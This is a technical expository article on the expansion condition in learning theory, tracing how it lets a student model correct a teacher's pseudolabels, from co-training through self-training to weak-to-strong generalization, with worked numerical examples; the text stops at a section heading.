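# The expansion condition in learning theory, from co-training to weak-to-strong learning

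## What expansion means and why it lets a student correct its teacher

In machine learning theory, the expansion condition is an assumption about the distribution of data. It holds when every set of inputs, up to some size, has a neighbourhood larger than the set itself by a fixed factor. Researchers use it to prove that a model trained on incomplete or partly wrong labels can become more accurate than those labels. The idea comes from graph theory. It entered learning theory in 2004 with co-training, in which two classifiers label data for each other, and later became part of the theory of self-training, domain adaptation and, from 2024, weak-to-strong learning, in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one.

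All of these settings have a teacher and a student. The teacher labels a set of inputs, and the student trains on these labels, called pseudolabels, without ever seeing the true ones. The teacher need not be a neural network. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) use a simple rule for film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains the word "horrible", and it abstains on every other review.

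It is not obvious why a student should ever do better than such a teacher. A powerful enough student can fit the pseudolabels perfectly, and then it repeats every error in them. Lang and colleagues point out that the teacher is a fixed function of the input, so its errors don't average out in a large sample as random noise would. The teacher mislabels every sarcastic review that contains the word "incredible", and training the student on more of these reviews reinforces the mistake.

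Yet students do improve on their teachers. The best-known case is a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) starts from it. A GPT-4-level model, trained only to fit the predictions of a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

The pessimistic prediction is sometimes right. Suppose the student for the film reviews is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then has no training error but has learned nothing beyond the rule. Lang and colleagues contrast it with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.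 This second student can improve on the rule when trained on the same pseudolabels, so the outcome depends on the student as well as the labels.

It also depends on the true labels, in a way that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal. Suppose a student and a teacher disagree on 30 inputs, and there are only two possible labels. Either the student or the teacher is right on each input, but the inputs and pseudolabels would be the same whether the student were right on all 30 or the teacher were.

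Li and Cai (2026) give a worked example for regression in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. Whether dropping v helps depends on the true function, which doesn't affect the inputs, the pseudolabels or the student. If the truth is ½u + v, the dropped term was correct, and the student's mean squared error is 4.25, compared with the teacher's 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the dropped term was wrong, and the student's error is 8.25, compared with the teacher's 11.25.

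Any proof that the student improves must therefore assume something about how the truth relates to the inputs or to the student's training. Zeinalpour and Najafi list explanations that rely on a student with greater capacity than the teacher, heavier regularisation (a penalty that keeps the student simple) or stopping the training early. Expansion is instead an assumption about which inputs lie close to each other.

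### Neighbourhoods and expanding sets

The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs that count as close to it, under a chosen definition of closeness. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) give each input a set of altered versions, such as a picture cropped or recoloured and then slightly distorted. Two inputs are neighbours when these sets overlap. For text, Lang and colleagues suggest using fluent paraphrases as neighbours. The neighbourhood of a set S, written N(S), is the union of its members' neighbourhoods.

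Suppose six inputs, A to F, are arranged in a ring, and each input's neighbours are itself and the inputs on either side of it. The neighbourhood of A is then F, A and B, three times the size of the set containing only A. A and B together have a neighbourhood of four inputs (F, A, B and C), twice their number. A, B and C have a neighbourhood of five, a ratio of 5/3. Scattered sets expand more. For example, A and D are on opposite sides of the ring, and their neighbourhood contains all six inputs, three times their number.

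The expansion factor c is the smallest of these ratios over all the sets the condition covers. On the ring, c is 2 if the condition covers sets of one or two inputs, and 5/3 if it also covers sets of three. When some inputs are more likely than others, probabilities replace counts, and the condition becomes P(N(S)) ≥ c · P(S).

Suppose instead that A, B and C form one triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single line joins C to D. The only neighbor outside the set A, B, C is now D, so the set's ratio drops to 4/3. Without the line between C and D, the ratio is 1, which means the set does not expand. The two triangles are then disconnected, and what holds on one has no bearing on the other.

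The condition has to be limited to sets below some size, because the set of all inputs cannot grow. The limit also affects how large c can be, since small sets usually expand by a larger factor than large ones. For example, the ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, which are the strings of ten zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbours if they differ in one digit. Hoory, Linial and Wigderson (2006), in *Expander Graphs and Their Applications*, give a formula for the smallest possible boundary of a set of corners of a given size. By that formula, a single corner has a neighbourhood of 11, including itself. The worst set of 56 corners has a neighbourhood of 176, a factor of about 3.1, and the worst set of 176 corners has one of 386, a factor of about 2.2. In learning, the sets that have to expand are often sets of the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is accurate, the condition needs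 to hold only for small sets, which is a weaker requirement on the data.

### Edge expansion, conductance and the Cheeger constant

Graph theorists had measured the same property in several ways long before it reached learning theory. One measure, edge expansion, is the smallest ratio of lines leaving a set to points in the set, among all sets with at most half the graph's points. It is 2/3 for the ring and 1/3 for the two joined triangles.

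Vertex expansion counts the points outside the set that those lines reach. The two measures can differ. In the joined triangles, two lines leave the set A, B, but both end at C, so the edge ratio is 1 and the vertex ratio is 1/2. The expansion factor c also counts the points in the set itself, so it equals one plus the vertex ratio. Counting points suits a theory of errors because the theory concerns how many inputs get a wrong label, and two lines to the same input still make only one error.

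Conductance is a weighted version of edge expansion. For each set with at most half the total weight, divide the weight of the lines leaving the set by the total weight of all lines at its members. Conductance is again the value for the worst set. Each ratio is the probability that a random walker somewhere in the set leaves it at the next step. On the ring, a walker in A, B, C leaves with probability 1/3. Jerrum and Sinclair introduced conductance in the late 1980s to show how quickly a random walk's position stops depending on where it started.

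Edge expansion is the discrete version of the Cheeger constant, named after the geometer Jeff Cheeger, and many authors use the same name for both. Any cut that divides a smooth space in two has a ratio of the cut's size to the volume of the smaller piece, and the Cheeger constant is the smallest such ratio. A dumbbell with a thin neck has a much smaller Cheeger constant than a ball. Wei and colleagues note that if the neighbourhood of an input is everything within distance r of it, the expansion factor is at least e^(ηr), where η is the Cheeger constant of the distribution. The factor is therefore at least 3 once ηr reaches about 1.1.

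### The counting argument

In a simplified example with only two possible labels, a class contains 100 equally likely inputs, all with the same true label. The teacher mislabels 20 of them, so its error rate α on this class is 0.2. Every set of at most 20 inputs has a neighbourhood within the class, counting the set itself, that is at least 3 times the size of the set. The student gives neighbours the same label and, within that constraint, fits the teacher's pseudolabels as closely as it can.

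Suppose such a student repeats 12 of the teacher's 20 errors. Those 12 inputs have at least 36 inputs in their neighbourhood. The student gives each of the 36 the same label as a neighbour it gets wrong, and they all share one true label, so it is wrong on all 36. The teacher mislabelled at most 20 of them, so on at least 16 the teacher is right and the student disagrees with it. The student also disagrees with the teacher on the 8 errors it does not repeat, which brings the total to at least 16 + 8 = 24 disagreements.

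A student that is right everywhere disagrees with the teacher on 20 inputs, exactly the ones that the teacher got wrong. So the student with 12 repeated errors fits the pseudolabels worse than the truth does, and training for the best fit will not select it. The same sum for other numbers of repeated errors gives this:

| Teacher errors repeated | Inputs the student gets wrong, at least | Of those, inputs the teacher got right, at least | Teacher errors corrected | Disagreements with the teacher, at least |
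|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 12 | 36 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The top row shows that a student that treats neighbours alike cannot copy its teacher perfectly, with no disagreements. If it repeats all 20 of the teacher's errors, it must make at least 40 more.

If the student repeats 10 errors, their neighbourhood has at least 30 members, of which at least 10 lie outside the mislabelled 20. Adding the 10 errors the student corrects gives at least 20 disagreements with the pseudolabels. The correct student also has 20, so fit to the pseudolabels no longer reliably distinguishes the two. In general, if the teacher mislabels m inputs and the student repeats r of those errors, there are at least (cr − m) + (m − r) = (c − 1)r disagreements. The student can fit the pseudolabels as well as the correct student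 does only if r is at most m/(c − 1), which here is 20/2 = 10. Wei and colleagues reach the same threshold in their general proof for self-training.

A student that disagrees with the teacher on no more than 20 inputs cannot make more new errors than it repeats old ones, because, compared with the correct labels, each new error adds a disagreement and each repeated error removes one. With 10 repeated errors and 10 new ones, the student is wrong on 20 inputs, as many as the teacher. This argument guarantees an improvement only if c is above 3, which is what Wei and colleagues require. If c is 5, the student can repeat at most 5 errors and add at most 5, so its error is at most half the teacher's.

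For a perfectly consistent student, the count is too cautious. It allows for a neighbourhood of the 12 inputs that includes all 20 mislabelled ones. But any neighbour among those 20 also gets the wrong label from the student, so it is already one of the 12. The other 24 members of the neighbourhood must then lie outside the 20, which brings the disagreements to 24 + 8 = 32. The same reasoning rules out even a single repeated error whenever c is above 2, so the student is right on all 100 inputs. Real networks, however, do give some neighbours different labels, and the bound that Wei and colleagues prove for their training objective, which penalises such differences without forbidding them, still includes a share of the teacher's error.

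### Expansion, consistency and separation

The argument needs three ingredients, and every later version of it uses some form of each. Only expansion is a property of the data alone. Suppose expansion failed, and the 20 mislabelled inputs had neighbours only among themselves. A student could then copy the teacher on all 100 inputs and still treat every pair of neighbours alike. It would have no disagreements with the teacher, so it would score better than the correct student, which has 20.

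The student must be consistent, giving neighbouring inputs the same label. The bag-of-words classifier is not consistent, because when a paraphrase changes "incredible" to "superb", its output goes from confidently positive to favouring neither label. Its errors on one phrasing do not carry over to the next, so training does not penalize them, however well the reviews expand.

Separation is the assumption that few inputs have neighbours with a different true label. The count relied on it to infer from a wrong label on one input that its neighbour's label was also wrong, and to include the correct student in the comparison. If many neighbours had different true labels, a student that was right everywhere would be inconsistent, and the best consistent student might spread a wrong label across the border between classes.

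Expansion trades off against separation and consistency. Widening the neighbourhoods, through a larger radius or more aggressive alterations of the inputs, never lowers the expansion factor and can raise it. But wider neighbourhoods also bring in inputs from other classes, which weakens separation, and they make consistency harder to achieve because the student must give the same label to inputs that have less in common. If every neighbourhood contained all the inputs, expansion would be perfect, but the only consistent student would be one that gives every input the same label.

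## Co-training: from independent views to expanding views

In co-training, two inputs are neighbours when they share one of two descriptions. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, using web pages as an example. Suppose a program has to find the home pages of university teachers. It can read the text on a page and the text of links to it from other pages. Each description is a view of the page, and Blum and Mitchell assume that either view is enough to determine the label.

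The program trains one classifier per view on a few labelled pages. The link classifier may learn that the words "my advisor" usually lead to a faculty page. Many unlabelled pages have such a link pointing to them, so the link classifier can label them and pass them to the page classifier as training data. The page classifier may then learn that "research interests" is common on these pages. It labels other pages with that phrase, including some that no "my advisor" link leads to, and the link classifier trains on those.

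Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. The task was to identify course home pages, which made up 22% of the pages, starting with 12 labelled examples. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it could classify most confidently from a pool of 75 unlabelled pages, one as a course page and three as other pages. Over five runs, the page classifier's average error fell from 12.9% with the 12 labelled pages alone to 6.2% with co-training. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. When the two classifiers were combined by multiplying their probabilities, the error fell from 11.1% to 5.0%.

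To study why this works, Blum and Mitchell draw a graph with page texts on the left and link texts on the right. Each web page is a line joining its page text to its link text, so the inputs are lines rather than points, and two inputs are neighbours if their lines share an end. The counting argument needs separation, consistency and expansion, and this set-up guarantees the first two. Separation holds because each view determines the label, so lines that share an end have the same true label. Consistency holds because a classifier that uses only link text gives the same label to two pages with the same link text. Expansion depends on which page texts are joined to which link texts.

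If a learner only memorises, one labelled page fixes the label of every page in the same connected piece of the graph. Blum and Mitchell also work out how many unlabelled pages the learner needs to discover the connections. This number depends on the minimum cut, the smallest total probability of lines whose removal splits a piece in two. If these lines have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, the learner needs about 10,000 unlabelled pages before it can expect to see one of them. The minimum cut resembles expansion, but it is an absolute probability, whereas expansion compares the lines that leave a set with the size of the set.

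### Independence given the label

Memorising does not work when most texts occur only once. For such problems, Blum and Mitchell assume that the two views are independent given the label. The link text then carries no information about the page text among faculty pages, or among all other pages.

This is enough to calculate a student's error from its disagreement with the teacher. Take a teacher that reads link text and mislabels a share α of each class, and a student that reads page text and mislabels a share e of all pages. With only two labels, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Because of independence, the probabilities multiply:

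disagreement = α(1 − e) + e(1 − α) = α + e(1 − 2α)

Solving for the student's error gives

e = (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α)

If the teacher's error rate is 0.2 and the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate of 0.26, the student's error rate is (0.26 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.10, half the teacher's. Lang and colleagues later derived this formula as a special case of a more general bound.

Independence also determines how often the student and teacher are each right when they disagree, which cannot be measured from unlabelled data alone. In this example, they disagree on 26 out of 100 pages. The student is right on 18 of those (0.2 × 0.9 of all pages) and the teacher on 8 (0.1 × 0.8).

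The formula also shows why fitting the pseudolabels works. If α is below one half, the disagreement is smallest when e is 0, so the best-fitting student is the correct one. The teacher's errors are a fixed function of the link text, but the student uses only the page text, which is independent of the link text within each class. For the student, the errors therefore behave like random noise and average out. A worse teacher only means that the student needs more data. At α = 0.45, a perfect student disagrees with the teacher on 45% of pages and a student with 10% error disagrees on 46%, so it takes a large sample to tell them apart.

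When the teacher's error rate differs between the classes, the student that best fits its labels may be useless. Suppose the teacher misses two thirds of the faculty pages and makes no other mistakes. A student that labels every page negative disagrees with it only on the third of the faculty pages that the teacher found, whereas the correct student disagrees on the other two thirds. Blum and Mitchell therefore add the disagreement rate on the pages the teacher labelled positive to the rate on those it labelled negative. This sum increases linearly with the sum of the student's true error rates on the two classes, as long as the teacher's two error rates add up to less than 1. From this they prove that a link classifier only slightly better than chance, plus unlabelled data, is enough to learn the page classifier to any accuracy, provided the page classifier's task is learnable from randomly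 mislabelled examples.

The formula for e requires a value for α, but even without one, the disagreement is an upper bound on both error rates if both are below one half. This is because the disagreement, α + e(1 − 2α), is then at least α and, by symmetry, at least e. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, prove a guarantee of this kind for rules that may abstain and for any number of labels. Among the pages that the second rule gives a certain label and on which the first rule does not abstain, let d be the share that the first rule labels differently. If d is below one half for every label, the first rule's error on the corresponding class, where it does not abstain, is at most d/(1 − 2d), apart from a correction for sampling error. With d at 5%, the bound is about 5.6%.

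If two rules both swap "faculty" and "other", they agree with each other as well as two correct rules do. Agreement on unlabelled data can therefore identify the classes but not their names, so Dasgupta and colleagues use a small labelled sample to match names to classes. In a later journal paper, *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Balcan and Blum show that, under independence, one labelled example is enough to co-train linear separators, which are classifiers with a flat boundary between the classes.

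### Why one round was enough

If the views are independent, the classifiers don't need to take turns. The faculty pages that "my advisor" links lead to have text that is typical of all faculty pages, as in a random sample. A page classifier trained on enough of them has therefore in effect trained on the whole class, even if such links lead to only one faculty page in a thousand.

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced independence with a weaker condition, weak dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state it for the positive examples as follows. There is a constant τ above 0 such that, for every set S₁ of values of the first view and every set S₂ of values of the second,

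Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ τ · Pr(S₂)

So knowing the first view can make a set of values of the second view less likely, but only by a limited factor. Balcan and colleagues show that this condition is still very strong. Suppose the link classifier is confident on a tiny set S₁, and the page classifier trains on those pages until its own confident set S₂ contains 99% of them. Page texts outside S₂ then make up at most 1% of the pages in S₁ and, by weak dependence, at most 1%/τ of the whole class. If τ is 0.1, S₂ contains at least 90% of the class after a single round, however small S₁ was.

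Real pages are unlikely to behave like this. Even among faculty pages, a page whose link mentions a physics laboratory probably mentions physics too. Blum and Mitchell saw the strength of their theorem as a reason to doubt its assumption. Under independence, every faculty page text that occurs does so with every faculty link text. Only four labellings of the graph then give both ends of every line the same label: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. Unlabelled data would therefore almost determine the correct labelling. Blum and Mitchell left open how far one could relax independence and still prove that co-training works.

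### The expansion condition of 2004

Balcan and colleagues replaced independence with expansion. In their version of co-training, a classifier is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. Let S₁ be the set of values of the first view on which the first classifier is confident, and S₂ the same for the second. With all probabilities taken within the positive class, the class is ε-expanding if, for every choice of S₁ and S₂,

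Pr(exactly one view confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both confident), Pr(neither confident)]

The only useful examples are those on which exactly one view is confident, because one classifier can then provide a label that the other lacks. The expansion condition guarantees that such examples exist at every stage.

This condition can be expressed using the expansion factor c. The set is the examples on which both views are confident, and its neighbourhood is the examples on which at least one is. As long as the set is no larger than the remainder, where neither view is confident, the neighbourhood is at least 1 + ε times as large as the set, so c is 1 + ε. Later, the remainder is too small for the set to keep growing by a fixed factor, and the minimum in the condition becomes the size of the remainder. The condition then compares the remainder with the useful examples, those on which exactly one view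 is confident. In the graph of page texts and link texts, the useful examples are the lines that leave the confident region, so the condition is a form of edge expansion, or conductance.

Suppose there are three page texts and three link texts, all belonging to faculty pages, and each text occurs with exactly two texts of the other kind. The six possible pages form a ring. If some pages have two confident views and others have none, at least two pages have exactly one. In the worst case there are two pages of each kind, so ε is 1. Suppose two memorising classifiers start from a single known page text, which two of the six pages contain. After one round, four pages have at least one view that a classifier recognises, and after two rounds all six do. If every page text occurred with every link text, as independence requires, one round would be enough. If each page text occurred with only one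 link text, the texts would form three unconnected pairs and ε would be 0. The classifiers would learn the one link text that goes with the known page text and then stop, because that link text would not identify any new pages.

Balcan and colleagues also define left-right expansion, a slightly stronger condition that is easier to compare with the older ones. The positive class is ε-right-expanding if Pr(S₂) ≥ (1 + ε) · Pr(S₁) whenever Pr(S₁) ≤ 1/2 and Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ 1 − ε. Left expansion is the same with the views exchanged, and left-right expansion requires both. Left-right expansion implies the main condition with ε/(1 + ε) in place of ε, but the converse does not always hold.

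Left-right expansion requires much less of the data than the earlier conditions. Suppose S₁ contains 1% of the positive class and S₂ contains 99% of those examples. Under independence, S₂ must contain 99% of the whole class. Under weak dependence with τ = 0.1, it must contain at least 90%. Under left-right expansion with ε = 0.2, it is guaranteed to contain only 1.2%. One round is therefore no longer enough, which gives the first theoretical reason to repeat the exchange, as the practical algorithms had done from the start.

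Two examples satisfy expansion but not weak dependence. In one, each view is a point with d coordinates, and the positive points fill a rectangular box. The second view is a copy of the first, except that one randomly chosen coordinate has a new random value within the box. If two smaller boxes don't overlap along any coordinate, a point in one can never be paired with a point in the other, so weak dependence fails. The class is still ε-expanding, with ε at least a constant divided by d. The guaranteed growth is slower when d is larger because changing a single coordinate then has less effect.

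In the other example, the data in each view fall into many clusters of equal probability, and all members of a cluster have the same label. Each positive cluster in the first view occurs with only three positive clusters in the second, whereas under independence it would occur with all of them. Most pairs of positive clusters therefore never occur together, so weak dependence fails again. But if the links between clusters form an expander graph, a label spreads from one cluster to three, then to the clusters linked to those, and so on. A random graph with three links per node is an expander with high probability.

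The cluster example uses a weaker version of the condition, in which only confident sets that the learners could produce have to expand. A learner that assumes each cluster has a single label never splits a cluster, so sets that contain only part of a cluster don't have to expand. Whether data count as expanding therefore depends partly on the learner.

### Learners that are never confident but wrong

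To weaken the assumption about the data, Balcan and colleagues make a stronger one about the learners. Each learner trains only on positive examples and outputs a set of examples it is confident are positive. This set must never contain a negative example. With high probability, it must also contain all but a small share of the positive class, measured on whatever distribution of positives the learner trains on. Few kinds of classifier come with such a guarantee, but a learner for boxes can meet it by outputting the smallest box around the positive examples it has seen. The true box contains all these examples, so it also contains the smallest box.

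Only the positive class has to expand. This suits tasks such as finding documents on one topic, because the positives have a lot in common and the negatives may be about anything else.

The assumption removes the problem of wrong pseudolabels, which Blum and Mitchell's formula had solved. Their teacher could mislabel a fifth of its inputs, and they allowed the two views to contradict each other on some examples, which only adds noise under independence. In the 2004 theorem, the teacher error rate α is zero, so the pseudolabels are incomplete but never wrong. The theorem therefore proves coverage expansion but does not address pseudolabel correction.

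### How the confident sets grow

In each round, both learners train on all the unlabelled examples on which at least one view is confident, treating them as positive. Call the old confident sets S₁ and S₂ and the new ones T₁ and T₂. Lemma 1 covers the early phase, when the examples with both views confident are no more probable than those with neither. It assumes that each new set misses at most a share ε/8 of the training examples. Together they miss at most ε/4, so

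Pr(T₁ and T₂) ≥ (1 − ε/4) · Pr(S₁ or S₂)

By expansion, Pr(S₁ or S₂) is at least (1 + ε) · Pr(S₁ and S₂). The product of the two factors is at least 1 + ε/2, so the jointly confident share of the class grows by at least that factor each round.

With ε = 0.2, the growth factor is 1.1. Suppose both views are confident on 10% of the positive class. By expansion, at least one view is confident on 12% or more. Each learner may miss 2.5% of these examples, so after retraining both views are confident on at least 95% of them, or 11.4% of the class, which is above the 11% the lemma guarantees. Growing by a factor of at least 1.1 per round, the jointly confident share doubles within eight rounds. If it starts at 1%, the early phase lasts at most 42 rounds, because after that the share would be above one half.

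Lemma 2 applies once the examples on which both views are confident outnumber those on which neither is. Let γ be the share of the class on which at most one view is confident. By expansion, there are at least ε times as many examples with exactly one confident view as with none, so those with none make up at most γ/(1 + ε) of the class. If each learner misses at most a share γε/8 of its training examples, the share on which both views are confident grows by a factor of at least 1 + γε/8.

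This factor shrinks as γ does, but a smaller γ also means that less of the class remains to be covered. With ε = 0.2 and both views confident on 80% of the class, γ is 0.2 and at most 16.7% of the class has no confident view, so the training examples cover at least 83.3%. The learners together may miss up to 1% of these examples, so both views are confident on at least 82.5% of the class after the round. The lemma guarantees only 80.4%. In the proof of the main theorem, Balcan and colleagues use the fact that γ at least halves every 8/ε rounds, which is every 40 rounds here.

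The main theorem, Theorem 1, puts the two phases together. Let ρ be the share of the positive class on which at least one classifier is confident at the start, and ε_fin the error one is willing to accept at the end. Co-training reaches that error, with any desired probability below 1, after

N = O((1/ε) · log(1/ε_fin) + (1/ε) · (1/ρ))

rounds, where O(...) means "at most a constant times". The final classifier labels an example positive if either view is confident. The first term is for the late phase and the second for the early one. The second is larger than it has to be. Growth by a constant factor needs only about (1/ε) · log(1/ρ) rounds, so for a start at 1% the theorem has 100 where the logarithm would be below 5.

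In every round, each learner must have an error of at most ε · ε_fin/8 on the examples it trains on. For ε = 0.2 and a final error of 5%, this limit is 0.125%, or one example in 800. Any of the 2N training runs could fail, so the failure probability of each must be at most the total acceptable failure probability divided by 2N.

### In what sense expansion is necessary

If the two confident sets don't expand, there may be no example on which one view is confident and the other is not. Neither classifier can then help the other, and co-training stops. Balcan and colleagues therefore call expansion necessary "to some extent." They also point out that it isn't strictly necessary, because the condition covers every possible pair of confident sets and a particular run of co-training encounters only a few of them. A pair that fails to expand does no harm if the learners are unlikely to reach it.

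*A New Analysis of Co-Training* (Wang and Zhou, 2010) gives the exact condition for one version of co-training to succeed. In this version, labels spread along links between similar examples, and in each view a link joins any two examples that are similar enough. When links never join examples with different labels, co-training labels everything correctly if and only if the graph combining both views' links has a path from every unlabelled example to a labelled one. The condition has no constant ε, and the path may run through a single example.

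The parameter ε also limits how many rounds this takes. In Wang and Zhou's analysis, the number of rounds can be as large as the number of separate pieces in the two views' graphs. A long chain of clusters, each linked only to the next, satisfies their condition, but labels spread along it one cluster at a time. In the theorem of Balcan and colleagues, the number of rounds depends on ε, the starting share and the target error, and the number of clusters affects it only through these quantities.

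One can also check connectedness without knowing the unlabelled examples' true labels. Wang and Zhou took only the page text from Blum and Mitchell's course data, randomly split its features into two artificial views ten times, and chose the split that connected the most unlabelled pages to labelled ones. The graph of the unsplit text had 27 separate pieces, the combined graph of a random split had 13, and that of the chosen split had 9. Co-training on the chosen split always had a lower error than a classifier using the unsplit text, and nearly always did better than co-training on a random split.

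### When confident labels are wrong

Real learners are sometimes confident and wrong, and here Balcan and colleagues offer a heuristic analysis instead of a theorem. They follow two quantities from round to round. Coverage, cov, is the share of positive examples on which at least one view is confident. Opposite coverage, opp, is the share of negative examples on which at least one view is confident, which is always a mistake. They assume that the two views contradict each other on a fraction η of examples, so that confidence can cross from one class to the other. They also assume that both shares expand in the same way:

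new cov = cov + ε · cov · (1 − cov) + η · (increase in opp)

new opp = opp + ε · opp · (1 − opp) + η · (increase in cov)

Neither can exceed 1. Even if opp starts at zero, the growth of coverage gives it a foothold in the first round, and from then on it grows by itself. With ε = 1, η = 0.01, an initial coverage of 1% and equally many positives and negatives, the equations give these figures:

| Round | Positives covered | Negatives wrongly covered | Overall accuracy |
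|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 1.7% | 72.9% |
| 7 | 72.4% | 3.5% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 7.2% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 13.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| 12 | 100% | 69.8% | 65.1% |

For the first several rounds, the errors have little effect on accuracy. They roughly double each round, but so does the correct coverage, which started much larger. Once nearly all the positives are covered, coverage can barely grow, while the errors keep multiplying. Accuracy rises only while cov · (1 − cov) is larger than opp · (1 − opp). The two are equal when cov + opp reaches 1, which is also when accuracy on the positives equals accuracy on the negatives. In the table, this happens between rounds 8 and 9.

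Balcan and colleagues checked this pattern on simulated expander graphs. Each view had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters, and each cluster in the first view had links to three clusters in the second. A link led to a random cluster of the same class with probability 1 − η and to one of the opposite class with probability η. They let confidence spread from a set of positive clusters in the first view, with η set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In all three cases, coverage of the positives grew exponentially, and accuracy on the negatives fell exponentially after a delay. Overall accuracy began to drop roughly where the two curves crossed, as the equations predict.

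Less noise only postpones the decline, because in the equations any η above zero eventually leads to confidence on every negative example. Stopping at the peak would require true labels to locate it, since the unlabelled data do not show which confident examples are negative. The decline occurs because expansion spreads wrong labels as effectively as correct ones. The counting argument limits errors by comparing the student's labels with the teacher's, but this model of co-training includes no such comparison, and a view that has become confident about an example stays confident.

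### What later co-training theory did about errors

Wang and Zhou's 2010 analysis also covers graphs with some links between examples of different classes. On these graphs, co-training labels everything correctly if and only if every unlabelled example is reachable, as before, and the correct labels contribute more weight than the wrong ones to each new example that labels spread to. Wang and Zhou give a sufficient condition for an accuracy of at least 1 − β when at most a small share β of the examples in each connected piece belong to the minority class. The condition is that correct labels outnumber wrong ones by a fixed margin in each piece that labels newly reach.

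Under independence, this margin is proportional to 1 − 2β, which has the same form as the factor 1 − 2α in Blum and Mitchell's formula. Without independence, the requirement applies to every step of a particular run and involves the true labels. It describes exactly what must happen for the run to succeed, but unlike expansion, it is not a property of the data that one could assume in advance.

Wang and Zhou's other approach does not need separate views. *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007) shows that two learners using the same features can also improve each other if they differ enough. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) gives a bound that guarantees an improvement in the first round only if the initial disagreement exceeds each classifier's error plus half the other's. Two classifiers with 10% error must therefore disagree on more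 than 15% of inputs for this guarantee to hold. By Blum and Mitchell's formula, they would disagree on 18% if their views were independent, while identical classifiers would never disagree.

This approach allows wrong labels, but the classifiers eventually stop improving. As they train on each other's labels, they become more alike, so each can correct fewer of the other's mistakes. Wang and Zhou prove that both the classifiers and their disagreement stabilise after some number of rounds. In their experiments on the course pages and three other data sets, the error rates generally levelled off once the disagreement did. Further rounds can even make the classifiers worse, because each is then in effect training on its own output. In the procedure they analyse, an example leaves the unlabelled pool as soon as one classifier has labelled it for the other, and later rounds don't revise that label.

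## Self-training with deep networks: expansion among neighbouring inputs

Co-training needs two separate descriptions of every example, but most data, such as photographs, come with only one. In self-training, a teacher trained on a few labelled photographs labels many unlabelled ones, and a student trains on these pseudolabels using the same pixels as input. Several successful methods also train the student to give altered copies of a photograph the same label.

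When Wei and colleagues first released their paper in 2020, the theory of self-training covered mainly linear models, often on data with a Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in every direction. Such results can be precise. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes one in which a teacher whose error starts below a fixed constant can bring a linear student close to the best possible error, using a number of unlabelled examples proportional to the number of input variables. Wei and colleagues wanted a theorem that also holds for deep networks, so they assumed nothing about the form of the classifier and instead assumed that the data expand.

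### An input and its neighbour as two views

Wei and colleagues relate their setting to co-training by treating an input and a random neighbour, such as two crops of the same photograph, as the two views. These views are far from independent, because if one crop shows a brown dog, the other shows the same dog. But expansion doesn't require independence, only that labels can spread from one photograph to the next through pairs of similar ones.

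Balcan and colleagues used one confident set per view. Here a single classifier is applied to both views, so the two sets become a single set S, and the examples on which exactly one view is confident become pairs with one member inside S and one outside. The 2004 condition, if unchanged, would require enough random pairs to cross the border of S. Wei and colleagues instead count the inputs outside S that have at least one neighbour inside it, even if that pair rarely occurs.

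The two counts can be very different. Suppose S contains 10% of a class and another 20% of the class has neighbours in S, but only one in 1,000 random alterations of those outside inputs falls in S. The neighbourhood of S is then three times as large as S, yet only one random pair in 5,000 goes from outside S into S.

The proof can count rare pairs in full because the training objective penalises the student for an input if even one allowed alteration changes the label. A single link between two inputs is therefore enough to penalise the student for labelling them differently. If the penalty were an average over random alterations, the student could give the two ends of a rare link different labels with almost no penalty. The proof would then have to weight links by how common they are, as in co-training.

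### Altered versions, neighbours and the consistency penalty

Write B(x) for the set of altered versions of an input x. It contains every point within a small distance r of some augmentation of x, such as a crop or a colour change. The neighbourhood of x is, as before, the set of inputs that share an altered version with it:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) and B(x′) overlap}

Without augmentations, two inputs are therefore neighbours if they are at most 2r apart. The version they share may be an image that never occurs in the data, but a student that is stable on both inputs still gives them the same label, because it gives each the same label as the shared version.

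A class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with at most a share a of the class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large, or one that covers the whole class:

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1} whenever P_i(V) ≤ a

P_i is the probability within class i, so neighbours from other classes don't count. The consistency penalty of a classifier G is the share of all inputs for which some altered version gets a different label:

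R(G) = P(some x′ in B(x) has G(x′) ≠ G(x))

Wei and colleagues use the same measure to define separation. They assume that the true labelling, which a perfect student would reproduce, has a penalty of at most μ. They expect μ to be small or negligible, which requires most of the data in different classes to be more than 2r apart.

### The population expands, but the training sample does not

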